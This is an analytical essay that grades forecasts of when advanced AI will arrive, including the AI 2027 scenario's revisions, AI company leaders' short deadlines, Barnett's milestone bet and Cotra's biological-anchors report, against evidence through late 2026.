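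Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029 in August, after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. He recommended Greenblatt's account of the evidence and agreed with its direction. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) says he had thought it plausible that much larger training runs would let AI succeed half the time at eight-hour tasks by that summer, which didn't happen. AI's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, was doubling every 135 days, compared with about 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Progress had sped up but hadn't leapt ahead, so someone who had given real weight to a leap was right to move their median later.

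In December 2025 the group replaced its model with the AI Futures Model, which put full coding automation about three years later than the old one. The largest reason was that the group now expected AI to help less with AI research before coding was fully automated. Lifland still adjusted the result by hand, placing the Automated Coder about 1.5 years later than the model did, and TED-AI about 1.5 years earlier, because the model left out AI's effects on chip design and the wider economy.

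### The headlines of January 2026

The Guardian covered the new model under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Inc. said Kokotajlo had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 and was now changing his mind. The Independent and the Daily Mirror ran similar stories.

AI Futures Project listed the errors in the coverage. The newspapers compared the old mode with a new figure closer to a median, which makes a forecast with a long late tail seem to have moved later even if it hasn't changed. They also attributed the new model's output to Kokotajlo, although the default display used the parameters of Lifland, who expects AGI several years later than Kokotajlo does. Finally, the displayed date was the model's output with every parameter set to its median, which can differ a lot from the median of all the simulations.

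The authors accepted part of the blame because they hadn't reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They changed the default display to Kokotajlo's parameters. The previous November, they had added a note to the scenario that distinguished its modal year from their medians.

A fair comparison still shows a substantial delay. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. The nine months that passed can't account for much of this, because neither man had expected AGI in 2025 and they learned little from its absence. They revised their forecasts mostly because progress was slower than they had expected and because they found faults in their model. The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, but wrong about how far and about what the date referred to.

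Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who helped to set the ten-task test for AGI, had dismissed *AI 2027* as a work of fiction. It is written as fiction, and his criticism is a reasonable warning to readers who might mistake a vivid story for a probable one. Each added detail makes a story less likely, as Lifland acknowledged to AXRP when he described the trade-off between being specific and being right. But *AI 2027* gives figures for AI speed-ups, company revenue and computing power at particular dates, so other people can check them against what happens.

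### How much of it has happened

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) began grading their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that the quantities in the scenario were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that rate, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave a higher figure, 75%, but they thought this was the worse measure. In July, with more data, they raised their overall estimate to about 75%.

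Second Thoughts, a newsletter, objected that the 65% came mainly from benchmark scores, data-centre construction and other measures only loosely tied to what AI can do in the world. On the most relevant measure, how much AI speeds up software research, the authors' own grading put progress at 17% of the prediction. The objection is strong because the scenario's fast takeoff depends on AI speeding up AI research. A reply from the authors' side pointed out that the leading AI companies' revenue, which was at 80% of the prediction in the February grading, had since overtaken it. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but it is weaker evidence that AI is speeding up research.

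By August the authors put the overall pace at 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. They judged the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate. It predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects and prioritize acquiring computing power, which as far as the authors knew hadn't happened.

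AI 2027's largest quantitative miss was its prediction of how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, as measured by a survey. The authors wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. A reader objected that this was selective, because the authors spend their days among people who react to every new model. One author agreed that, other things equal, people should trust the measure chosen in advance over his impression. He also thought that public awareness perhaps didn't belong in an estimate of technical progress at all. That is sensible, but he said so only after the prediction had failed, and leaving out public awareness would raise the score.

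Kokotajlo had tried the same exercise in 2021, when his median for AGI was about 2029. *What 2026 Looks Like* was a year-by-year story that he had meant to continue up to AGI and beyond, but he later said that he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. The notes to *AI 2027* credit the essay with foreseeing the rise of chatbots, models that reason step by step, US controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs, all more than a year before ChatGPT. That record is impressive, but the successes were picked afterwards, so they don't measure the essay's overall accuracy. The essay also expected AI propaganda to become a serious problem. Second Thoughts quoted an *AI 2027* author acknowledging that such propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared", and the reply from the *AI 2027* side pointed out that the prediction came from the older essay.

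### Earlier again

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues opened an update with "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their medians for TED-AI earlier by about a year and a half.

Most of the reasons were measurements. METR had revised its time-horizon tests, and newly evaluated models, including Claude Opus 4.6, continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. The authors also considered that researchers at AI companies kept saying automated research was near. They argued that if nobody at these companies expected an Automated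 Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the predictions of those who did expect one should count slightly in its favour.

In one change, Kokotajlo lowered the requirement for an Automated Coder. He had assumed that it would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, but Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he reduced this to one year. If the time horizon doubles steadily every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. His judgement may be correct, but it did not follow from any measurement. By August the authors called the requirement a huge weakness of the method, because nobody knows what time horizon, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder.

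### Extrapolating the speed-up

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore proposed in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* to extrapolate "coding uplift" instead, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that the uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. The simple version of this extrapolation uses only three numbers.

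| Input | Kokotajlo's median | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift in August 2026 | 2× | A METR study found 1.04–1.2×, probably too low; Anthropic's staff reported 4× |
| Time for (uplift − 1) to double | 5 months | Anthropic's surveys imply about 2 months, or 3.5 after a correction; colleagues he respects think it is slower |
| Uplift of an Automated Coder | 20× | The full model gives 32×, which they think is a little high |

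If *U* is today's uplift, *U\** the uplift required and *d* the doubling time, the wait for the Automated Coder is *d* × log₂[(*U\** − 1)/(*U* − 1)]. Kokotajlo's numbers give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts its arrival in May 2028.

In this formula, requiring 40× instead of 20× delays the date by only about five months, so uncertainty about the target matters little. This is the method's main advantage over time horizons. The doubling time matters most. If it is ten months instead of five, the Automated Coder arrives in early 2030. Today's uplift also matters and is surprisingly hard to measure. The date is May 2029 if the uplift was 1.2×, the top of METR's range, and September 2027 if Anthropic's staff were right about 4×.

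The full model adds the feedback effect of AI speeding up AI research, and changes in the supply of computing power and staff. The authors combined it with two other ways of setting the target, based on time horizons and on AI-company revenue. After further manual adjustments, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. They differed far more on the date by which they were 90% sure it would arrive, which was April 2030 for Kokotajlo and October 2070 for Lifland.

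All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, and he took this as some reason for confidence, since he had guessed the inputs without working out what they would imply. The authors conceded that they might still have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple model before choosing his own inputs. Because Kokotajlo guessed the inputs for all three methods, their agreement is also weaker evidence than it would be if different people had supplied them.

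A reader noticed that the two men's medians for TED-AI hadn't converged as the dates approached, and asked which milestones would settle the disagreement. One of them answered that this was "increasingly causing me angst". The two men share data, a model and an organisation, so most of their disagreement must come from judgements that the data don't yet constrain.

### The November revision

After spending time inside Anthropic, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translated this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7×, about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, the speed-up had been the quantity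 furthest behind the scenario.

This was a surprise by the authors' own published numbers. Less than three months earlier, even the distribution based on Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the group's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. A rival model that had given it a 20% chance would have become at least five times as credible relative to theirs. Their model had predicted progress that was too slow, the opposite of the error that titotal and the newspapers had led people to expect.

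The authors responded by keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. In those, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027, or somewhat later if the simulations also had to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2× in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The authors then concluded that the milestone would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. In August Kokotajlo had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

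Filtering a model in this way is legitimate if the model is roughly right and events have followed one of its unusual cases. If the model is wrong, the result is less trustworthy, because the few surviving simulations may match the new number for reasons unrelated to what happened at Anthropic. The authors looked for the fault but reached no strong conclusion. That should have widened their spread of dates, and their range of 35–65% for TED-AI before 2028 is wide.

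The evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt how much of the acceleration was due to AI. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more computing power for experiments, and in a model of Greenblatt's, doubling that computing power would by itself speed up progress by about 1.24×. He also distrusts the reports of individual speed-ups. Anthropic's staff estimated speed-ups as high as 12× in informal polls, and his own earlier analysis used 7×. He now calculates that at 7×, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models,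 and he doubts its researchers would agree.

At OpenAI, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to have frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. From these answers, Tadepalli derives a speed-up of only about 1.3× for researchers' labour and about 1.1× for overall progress. But the question compared new AI with older AI that was already useful, so the answers must understate the total benefit, and Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. His objection about experiments seems stronger. If it is right, Anthropic's progress is still as fast as METR found, but AI caused less of it, and the forecast of an intelligence explosion depends on AI causing the progress.

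Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revision but thought many of the people revising should have done so sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, and he asked what anyone had expected METR to find. That criticism only partly applies to the AI Futures Project, which had already shortened its timelines in April and again, slightly, in August. But the companies' statements had already pointed in the same general direction as METR's report, so such a large change in response to the report suggests that the project had given those statements too little weight.

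### Whether the goalposts moved

The group does well on most tests for an honest revision. It published probabilities before the events, gave its reasons before any deadline had passed, and moved its forecasts earlier when the evidence supported doing so. The record also supports the authors' explanation of the title. Alexander wrote at the launch that Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his mode was 2027, so the authors did not invent the distinction in January 2026 to escape a failed prediction.

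The title *AI 2027* is still a poor summary of what its authors believed. Most people who hear of the forecast will never see its launch blog post, and the authors chose the name knowing that one of them had a median four years later than 2027. They can fairly correct a newspaper that reports the mode as a confident prediction, but they had reason to expect that mistake.

If, in April 2025, Kokotajlo gave a 40% chance that something like the AI in the story would exist by the end of 2027 and a sceptic gave 4%, its absence would reduce the odds on his forecast relative to the sceptic's by a little over a third. The odds on the November forecast would fall further. The whole group now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so a miss would count against its members more than it would have when they chose the title.

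The predicted event has changed several times. The 2025 model predicted a superhuman coder, its successor predicts an Automated Coder, a similar but somewhat weaker milestone, and the November update focuses on the Superhuman AI Researcher and TED-AI. Switching to a weaker milestone can make a forecast look better because the weaker one comes sooner, but this switch didn't hide the delay, since the authors also made their dates about three years later. They defined each milestone, so readers can still check the old forecast.

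In August, the authors announced that they would start forecasting when AI milestones would arrive "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible", a decision that deserves more suspicion. They had been unclear before, since their supplementary material implied that they allowed for government intervention and other deliberate slowdowns, but some of them had been assuming there would be none. They explained the change openly and edited the supplementary material to match.

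Leaving out slowdowns makes a forecast of how soon AI could arrive more useful to someone deciding whether to slow it down, because the forecast doesn't already include a guess about that decision. It also makes the earlier medians harder to compare with the later ones, since it could account for part of any move towards earlier dates. That part is probably small here, given how much the measurements changed.

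The larger problem is that the forecast may be hard to score, because it applies only if there is no "substantial deliberate slowdown". In November the authors called for a pause, ideally across the whole industry and followed by an international agreement. If governments or companies do what they recommend, the condition fails and the forecast for 2027 can't be scored. If companies delay a few releases and the milestone arrives late, people will argue over whether the delays count as a substantial deliberate slowdown, so the phrase needs a definition before 2027 begins. The authors could avoid the argument by also publishing an unconditional probability, which can be scored whatever governments and companies do. For example, someone who gives the milestone a 60% chance at full speed and 10% after a slowdown, and who thinks a slowdown is 25% likely, should also publish 47.5%.

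## AI company leaders' short deadlines

The heads of AI companies see unreleased models and internal measurements that outside forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, mostly have to guess at. They also have products and shares to sell, which gives them a reason to say that something extraordinary is close. Several have made predictions with deadlines only a few years or even months away. The deadline for one prediction by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, passed in September 2025.

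### 90% of the code

In March 2025 Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that in "three to six months" AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it "may" be writing "essentially all of the code". The Council's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, shows that he was answering a question about jobs across the economy. He added that human programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure. Fortune (2025) took him to mean 90% of all the code produced, which is the natural reading, but one of its captions changed "may" to "will" in the twelve-month claim.

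The prediction was bold. Until February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

By September 2025, Amodei was saying that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. A month later he told Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" at Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said that was true "on many teams", but not uniformly.

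In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Greenblatt checked the claim using public statements and private conversations with Anthropic staff. He estimated that AI was writing about half of the company's merged code and that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. Counting throwaway scripts would have brought the total closer to 90%, but he doubted that most people understood Amodei to be including them. Unless this estimate was far off, the prediction had not come true by its deadline, even at Anthropic.

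The prediction did later come true at Anthropic. Claude's share of merged code had passed 80% by May 2026. Anthropic then reported in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that Claude's share of its code contributions was above 90% in September 2026. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) covered the original filing in October, and Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) covered an amended version in November. If Amodei's central guess was four and a half months, the real wait was three or four times as long. Greenblatt's guess of nine to fifteen months in all, which he made after the deadline, was much closer.

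The prediction did worse in its original scope, which extended beyond Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in January that AI was writing about 20–40% of the code at most other businesses. The S-1 figure covers only Anthropic, so it doesn't establish that the original claim has since come true.

Figures that Anthropic staff gave in speech were also higher than the company's measurements. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Four months later the company measured just over 80%. Anthropic explained that its leaders had been counting scripts and experimental code, while the lower figure counted only merged lines that the company could trace to Claude. That probably accounts for much of the gap, but people who heard "pretty much 100%" could not have known what it counted.

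Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of forecasts, marks Amodei's prediction "False in the relevant sense", on the grounds that the number of lines of code isn't a relevant measure. This is the right verdict for the wrong reason, because Amodei predicted who would write the code and made no claim about how useful it would be.

### Narrowing the scope

In early 2026 Amodei defended the prediction in an interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said it had come true "at least at some places", that it was "a very weak criterion", and that people had misunderstood him as saying that companies would no longer need 90% of their software engineers.

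He was right about the misunderstanding and right that the criterion was weak. Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but METR estimated that the company's overall progress was only about twice as fast as its historical rate. Writing 90% of the lines of code is also much easier than doing 90% of an engineer's tasks, which include testing, setting up computers and writing design documents.

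But narrowing "the code" to the code at Anthropic moves the goalposts. The change is easy to miss because the percentage stays the same. Someone who predicted that 90% of new cars would be electric by 2025 couldn't claim success by pointing to Norway. Any broad prediction is likely to come true somewhere, and a company that makes a coding tool and whose engineers use it all day is about the most favourable place for this one.

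The narrower claim may matter more for forecasts of danger, because the feared feedback loop depends on how much AI companies automate their own work. It would have been a better prediction in March 2025, but it would still have missed its deadline.

### Powerful AI by early 2027

That same month, Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations on AI policy and wrote in a blog post about them that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The term "powerful AI" comes from Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where it means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do on a computer, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

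In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written around October 2025, Greenblatt worked out what AI should be able to do if Anthropic's forecast is right. It should be able to do virtually all AI research and development without human help. It should also be able to take over the remote part of scientific research at almost any given company or laboratory, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He would call the forecast clearly false if AI obviously can't do these things by the start of July 2027. Automation of AI research is the easiest of these to judge, at least for people inside the companies.

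Anthropic never attached a probability to its prediction. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, but in the submission itself the company wrote only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Amodei's essay made an even weaker claim, allowing that powerful AI might take much longer. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said with 70 or 80 percent confidence that Nobel-level AI would arrive in two, three or "maybe four years". Spreading the midpoint, 75%, evenly over four years would put only about 37% before March 2027. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%, while his own estimate was 6%.

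Anthropic did not give a numerical probability, so it is unclear how much a failure should count against its forecast. If the date passes without powerful AI, the odds on its forecast relative to Greenblatt's should fall by nearly half if Anthropic meant 50%, but by only a fifth if it meant 25%. If powerful AI arrives on time, the odds should rise about eightfold if Anthropic meant 50% and about fourfold if it meant 25%.

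Greenblatt also wanted a way to check the forecast before 2027. Anthropic had published few intermediate predictions, so he derived some from the *AI 2027* scenario. He compressed its remaining timeline to about 60% of its length and worked out what should happen during 2026 if powerful AI were to arrive in March 2027. The last column of the table gives the nearest available evidence, which doesn't always measure exactly what was predicted.

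| Date | What the forecast would need | What happened around then |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI makes research engineers 1.8× as productive and usually completes day-long tasks | Anthropic's research staff put their own output at about 4×, which the company thinks is somewhat too high |
| June 2026 | Almost 3×, and two-week tasks | METR had found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time |
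| September 2026 | 5×, and tasks of many months | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model-development tasks |
| December 2026 | AI fully automates research engineering | Humans still led development at Anthropic in November |

Claude took the lead, under human supervision, on 26% of Anthropic's tasks, according to a company assessment that iProfesional's *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic* (2026) reported in September. Claude played some part in over 90% of tasks. Anthropic's post on measuring the pace of AI development says Claude led under 1% of tasks in February, so the share is rising very fast, but it is still a long way from full automation.

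Progress has been slower than Anthropic's forecast required but faster than Greenblatt expected. He thought that by December 2026 AI would make engineers about 1.75 times as productive and would typically manage tasks nearly a day long. The trend he extrapolated had AI reaching 16 hours on METR's measure at the end of 2026, and a model passed that mark at least six months early. He had also written that he would raise his estimate from 6% to about 15% if, by June, engineers were three times as productive and AI was usually completing tasks several weeks long. The staff poll supports the first condition. Sixteen hours is far short of the several weeks in the second, though METR said it was near the top of what it could measure.

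Amodei has loosened the forecast but hasn't dropped it. Asked in January 2026 whether he stood by 2026–27, he said he didn't think the forecast would turn out to be far off. He told Patel it was a "hunch", giving even odds of one to two years, "maybe more like one to three", and 90% within ten years. The one-to-three-year range ends in early 2029. He made this revision well before the deadline, which counts in its favour. He also said that if the country of geniuses existed, everyone in Washington would know it, which rules out claiming later that it arrived unnoticed.

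Anthropic may choose not to use such a system even if it can build one. According to Europa Press, Anthropic warns in the amended filing that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress, based on what it expects of future models. But it doesn't expect to be able to let Claude build its successors safely without meaningful human oversight, even once that is technically possible. Greenblatt's test depends on what AI is able to do, so it would still apply if Anthropic didn't use the system, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether it had been met.

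### Software engineering from end to end

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, Amodei said that models might be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all, of what software engineers do end-to-end", according to a transcript from A Letter a Day. *We're 6-12 Months Away From AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do* (Rahul M, 2026) quoted him as first saying "I think… I don't know", but its headline omitted this hedge and changed "most, maybe all" to "everything".

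The twelve months end on 20 January 2027. A few weeks after Davos, Amodei gave Patel a longer range of one or two years for end-to-end coding, so he may not regard January as a deadline.

As of December 2026, AI clearly doesn't do "all" of the engineers' work at Anthropic. In May, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended coding problems, as judged by another copy of Claude, up from 26% six months before. But the company wrote in June that Claude was still much worse than people at choosing goals, and that human review of Claude's code had become a bottleneck. It is harder to tell whether AI does "most" of the work. Engineers there now mainly direct and review, so the answer depends on how much of their job that was before, and the 26% figure covers research as well as engineering. Amodei said only that this "might" happen.

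### Musk's next year

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, said in 2024 that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year". In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year and that, if it didn't, it would come "next year for sure". *2025 in AI predictions* quotes both statements. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) adds that he replied "Next year" when asked in May 2024 how long it would be until AGI, and that he later gave xAI's Grok 5 model a 10% chance of achieving it.

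If the event were equally likely to happen in any given year, Musk could reasonably repeat the same waiting time after a miss, but that would not justify his growing confidence. He went from "probably" to "for sure" as his first date was running out, even though he had also changed his prediction to a harder one, from AI beating any one human to AI beating every human at everything. If "probably" meant 60%, a miss would cut the odds favouring his forecast over a sceptic's 5% forecast by a little more than half. If "for sure" meant 99%, a miss would cut those odds about 95-fold. Less than four weeks of 2026 remain, and no AI has met his definition.

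Amodei's main date, by contrast, stayed at 2026–27 from his 2024 essay until early 2026, when he widened the range. That consistency will make it possible to tell when the prediction has failed, though it doesn't make the prediction right.

### Commercial interest

The obvious explanation for such short deadlines is that they are good for business. Fortune (2026) noted in June that Anthropic published its figures on AI building AI, and called for an industry-wide pause, just as it prepared to go public at a value of almost $1 trillion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or getting AI to build better AI, and the filing as a claim that Anthropic will otherwise lose to its rivals. A company with that plan can hardly tell investors that AI is decades away from building better AI. Greenblatt thought Amodei had an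 incentive to make progress look fast and his old prediction look true.

Commercial interest doesn't determine the date, though, since leaders whose companies all gain from excitement about AI give dates that differ by years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who shared the stage with Amodei in Davos, put the chance of AI with human-level cognitive abilities by the end of the decade at 50%, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). OpenAI's internal goal was automated AI research by March 2028, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company might be quite wrong about the date.

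A company's purchases are another clue to what its leaders believe. Patel asked why Anthropic, if it expected a country of geniuses so soon, wasn't buying as much computing power as it could. Amodei answered that he was much less sure how quickly revenue would follow, and that a company that bought a trillion dollars' worth of computing a year and took in only $800 billion would go bankrupt. That is a good reason for caution, but someone less confident about the technology would also buy cautiously, so the purchases don't show which he believes.

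Company leaders' forecasts have also recently been more accurate than most. Todd found them only slightly too optimistic over a period in which experts, superforecasters and the public all underestimated progress. If commercial interest alone explained the leaders' forecasts, their errors should have been larger than those of people without that interest.

But someone who always predicts fast progress will look perceptive whenever progress speeds up. Forecasts about 2025 alone are less favourable to the leaders. Taylor found that most of the predictions she collected about that year overestimated progress, though striking short-term predictions tend to come from people who expect a lot. Epoch AI found that a survey's median forecasts of 2025 test scores were mostly close, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Amodei's prediction about code was off by about a year. So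 the leaders' recent success is evidence that they know something, but some of it probably reflects a steady bias towards predicting fast progress that happened to match events.

Company leaders' better forecasts make it easier to tell whether they are speaking from knowledge or bias. Patel credits Amodei with correctly predicting in 2023 that within three years people would struggle to tell AI from an educated human in an hour's conversation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave at least a 60% chance that an AI would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. That forecast includes a probability, a date and an event, though "fully" still needs a definition.

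Greenblatt advised putting little trust in Amodei's offhand remarks and much more in specific claims in official documents, where more people check the facts. Anthropic's S-1 is such a document, and a company can be sued over false statements in one. But Anthropic also admits in it that data on its own pace arrive late, so it may not recognise a sharp acceleration until after it has happened, which limits the value of its inside knowledge.

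## Forecasters who said dangerous AI was decades away

Company leaders have mostly erred by naming dates that were too early. Other forecasters erred the other way, saying that AI able to threaten humanity was decades away, and several of them have since moved their dates much closer. Such forecasts rarely fail on a particular day. Instead, forecasters shorten their estimates of the time left whenever AI does something they had expected to take another ten or twenty years.

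The tests for pessimists' revisions also apply to the revisions these forecasters make. A forecaster who was wrong about how fast AI would advance may still be right that it will go well.

### An even-money bet against seven milestones

In April 2022 a post on LessWrong urged the leaders of the effective altruism movement to "pull the short-timelines fire alarm". Its author thought it more than 30% likely that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who later founded Mechanize with Ege Erdil, thought this was strongly overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to bet up to $1,000 at even odds that no more than one of seven milestones would be reached by 1 January 2026. Barnett reviewed the list in March 2023.

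| Milestone | Barnett's view in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every task in MMLU, the set of exam questions | The trend pointed above 90% within a few years, and guessing alone scores 25% |
| A training run of over 10³⁰ operations, or on $1 billion of hardware at cloud prices | Computing power was doubling every six months, which would be enough if it lasted |
| Over 90% on MATH, the competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
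| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test | Incorrect programs could pass the test |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Paul Christiano, whose criteria they used, may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at near-human speed | Still a good bet |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime |

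Barnett's reasoning was that the tasks in the bet would be trivial for AGI and very easy for anything a few steps short of it, so he would be "genuinely baffled" if AGI were imminent while AI still failed at them.

By November 2022, Barnett thought he would probably lose the bet. On 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, he conceded and paid, almost three years before the bet's deadline. He hadn't lost yet. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the bet required over 80% on each of its 57 tasks, and he doubted that GPT-4 had done that. He conceded because he thought that even a win would probably come down to a technicality. One of the two people who had taken the bet accepted the money but reserved the right to return it "should the world turn out unexpectedly in our favor". Besiroglu conceded in December 2023.

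In a comment on the Manifold forecasting market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett gave two reasons for the failure. His timelines were too long, and he hadn't noticed that he would lose if existing trends merely continued. The wording also made the bet riskier than it looked. If each of the seven milestones had only a 25% chance, and they were independent, the chance of reaching at least two would be 55%. They weren't independent, since progress in one kind of AI tends to come with progress in others, but anyone betting against "at least two of seven" at even odds needs to be very sceptical about nearly all of them.

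*Hurtling through 2026* notes that AI won gold at the 2025 Olympiad. Three years after the original exchange, one of its readers observed that AI had reached all the benchmark and mathematics milestones but neither of the two "real world" ones, the robot and the car. The person who wrote the fire-alarm post had predicted something like this in 2022. He expected danger to come from AI that was extremely good at software, and thought that driving and handling objects were largely unrelated problems. But by then he had retracted the post, mostly because he thought it wasn't constructive.

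Another reader told Barnett that he should now accept the three-to-seven-year forecast he had bet against. Barnett refused. He said his median for AI that does very well in college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, but his median for AI that radically transforms human life had moved only from about 2070 to 2047. He had written soon after offering the bet that there was a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy, so he didn't come up with the distinction after his forecast missed. The bet was also a lopsided test, because failure to reach the milestones would have been strong evidence against imminent AGI, while reaching them was compatible with AGI in 2027 or in 2047.

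The 2047 median in *Updating my AI timelines* (Barnett, 2022) is for the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%, or something equally drastic happens. Barnett's most likely year was around 2035. He had concluded that language models were closer to human-level reasoning than he had thought, and had cut his estimate of regulatory delay from 20 years to between 3 and 10. He had also seen almost everyone else's timelines shorten, but he recognised that this was weaker evidence and tried to adjust for a bandwagon effect.

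He added that AI could well be general and dangerous long before it made the economy grow that fast. So even in 2022, his forecast of 2047 didn't mean that AI would be safe for the next 25 years.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The most influential argument for a date around the middle of the century was Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020. Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy and now works at METR, asked how much computation it would take to train an AI that transforms the world, and when someone could afford it.

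Nobody knew how much computation AI would require, so Cotra took several guesses from biology. Some started from the computing power of a human brain and varied the length of time over which the AI would have to plan. Another counted all the computation that animal brains had done during evolution (*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander, 2026). Cotra took a weighted average of these guesses. She then projected "effective compute", which is the amount of computation a developer can buy multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms of the day use it. AI would arrive when effective compute reached the requirement.

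In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040 and raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She calculated that this increase implied that what she had learned in those two years was about three times as likely if such AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

Part of the change came from forecasting a different event. In 2020 she had pictured AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. In 2022 she thought AI that could automate most AI research would be enough, since it would soon lead to the rest. She said this openly and listed it first among her reasons, so she wasn't moving the goalposts, but her expectations about AI progress itself changed by less than ten years. She also found that she had underestimated almost tenfold how much computation a dollar bought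 in 2020.

Cotra was unusually frank about her incentives. She had a motive to revise her timelines too slowly, because a big revision would make people doubt that her old view had been reasonable. But she also faced social pressure to shorten them, since most of her friends believed in short timelines and, for two years, people had kept telling her that hers were too long and hardly ever that they were too short.

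According to Alexander's retrospective, she was nearly right about several hard things. She foresaw that progress would come from enormous data centres, and her forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly close. Her largest error was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when their efficiency roughly tripled each year. Overall, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

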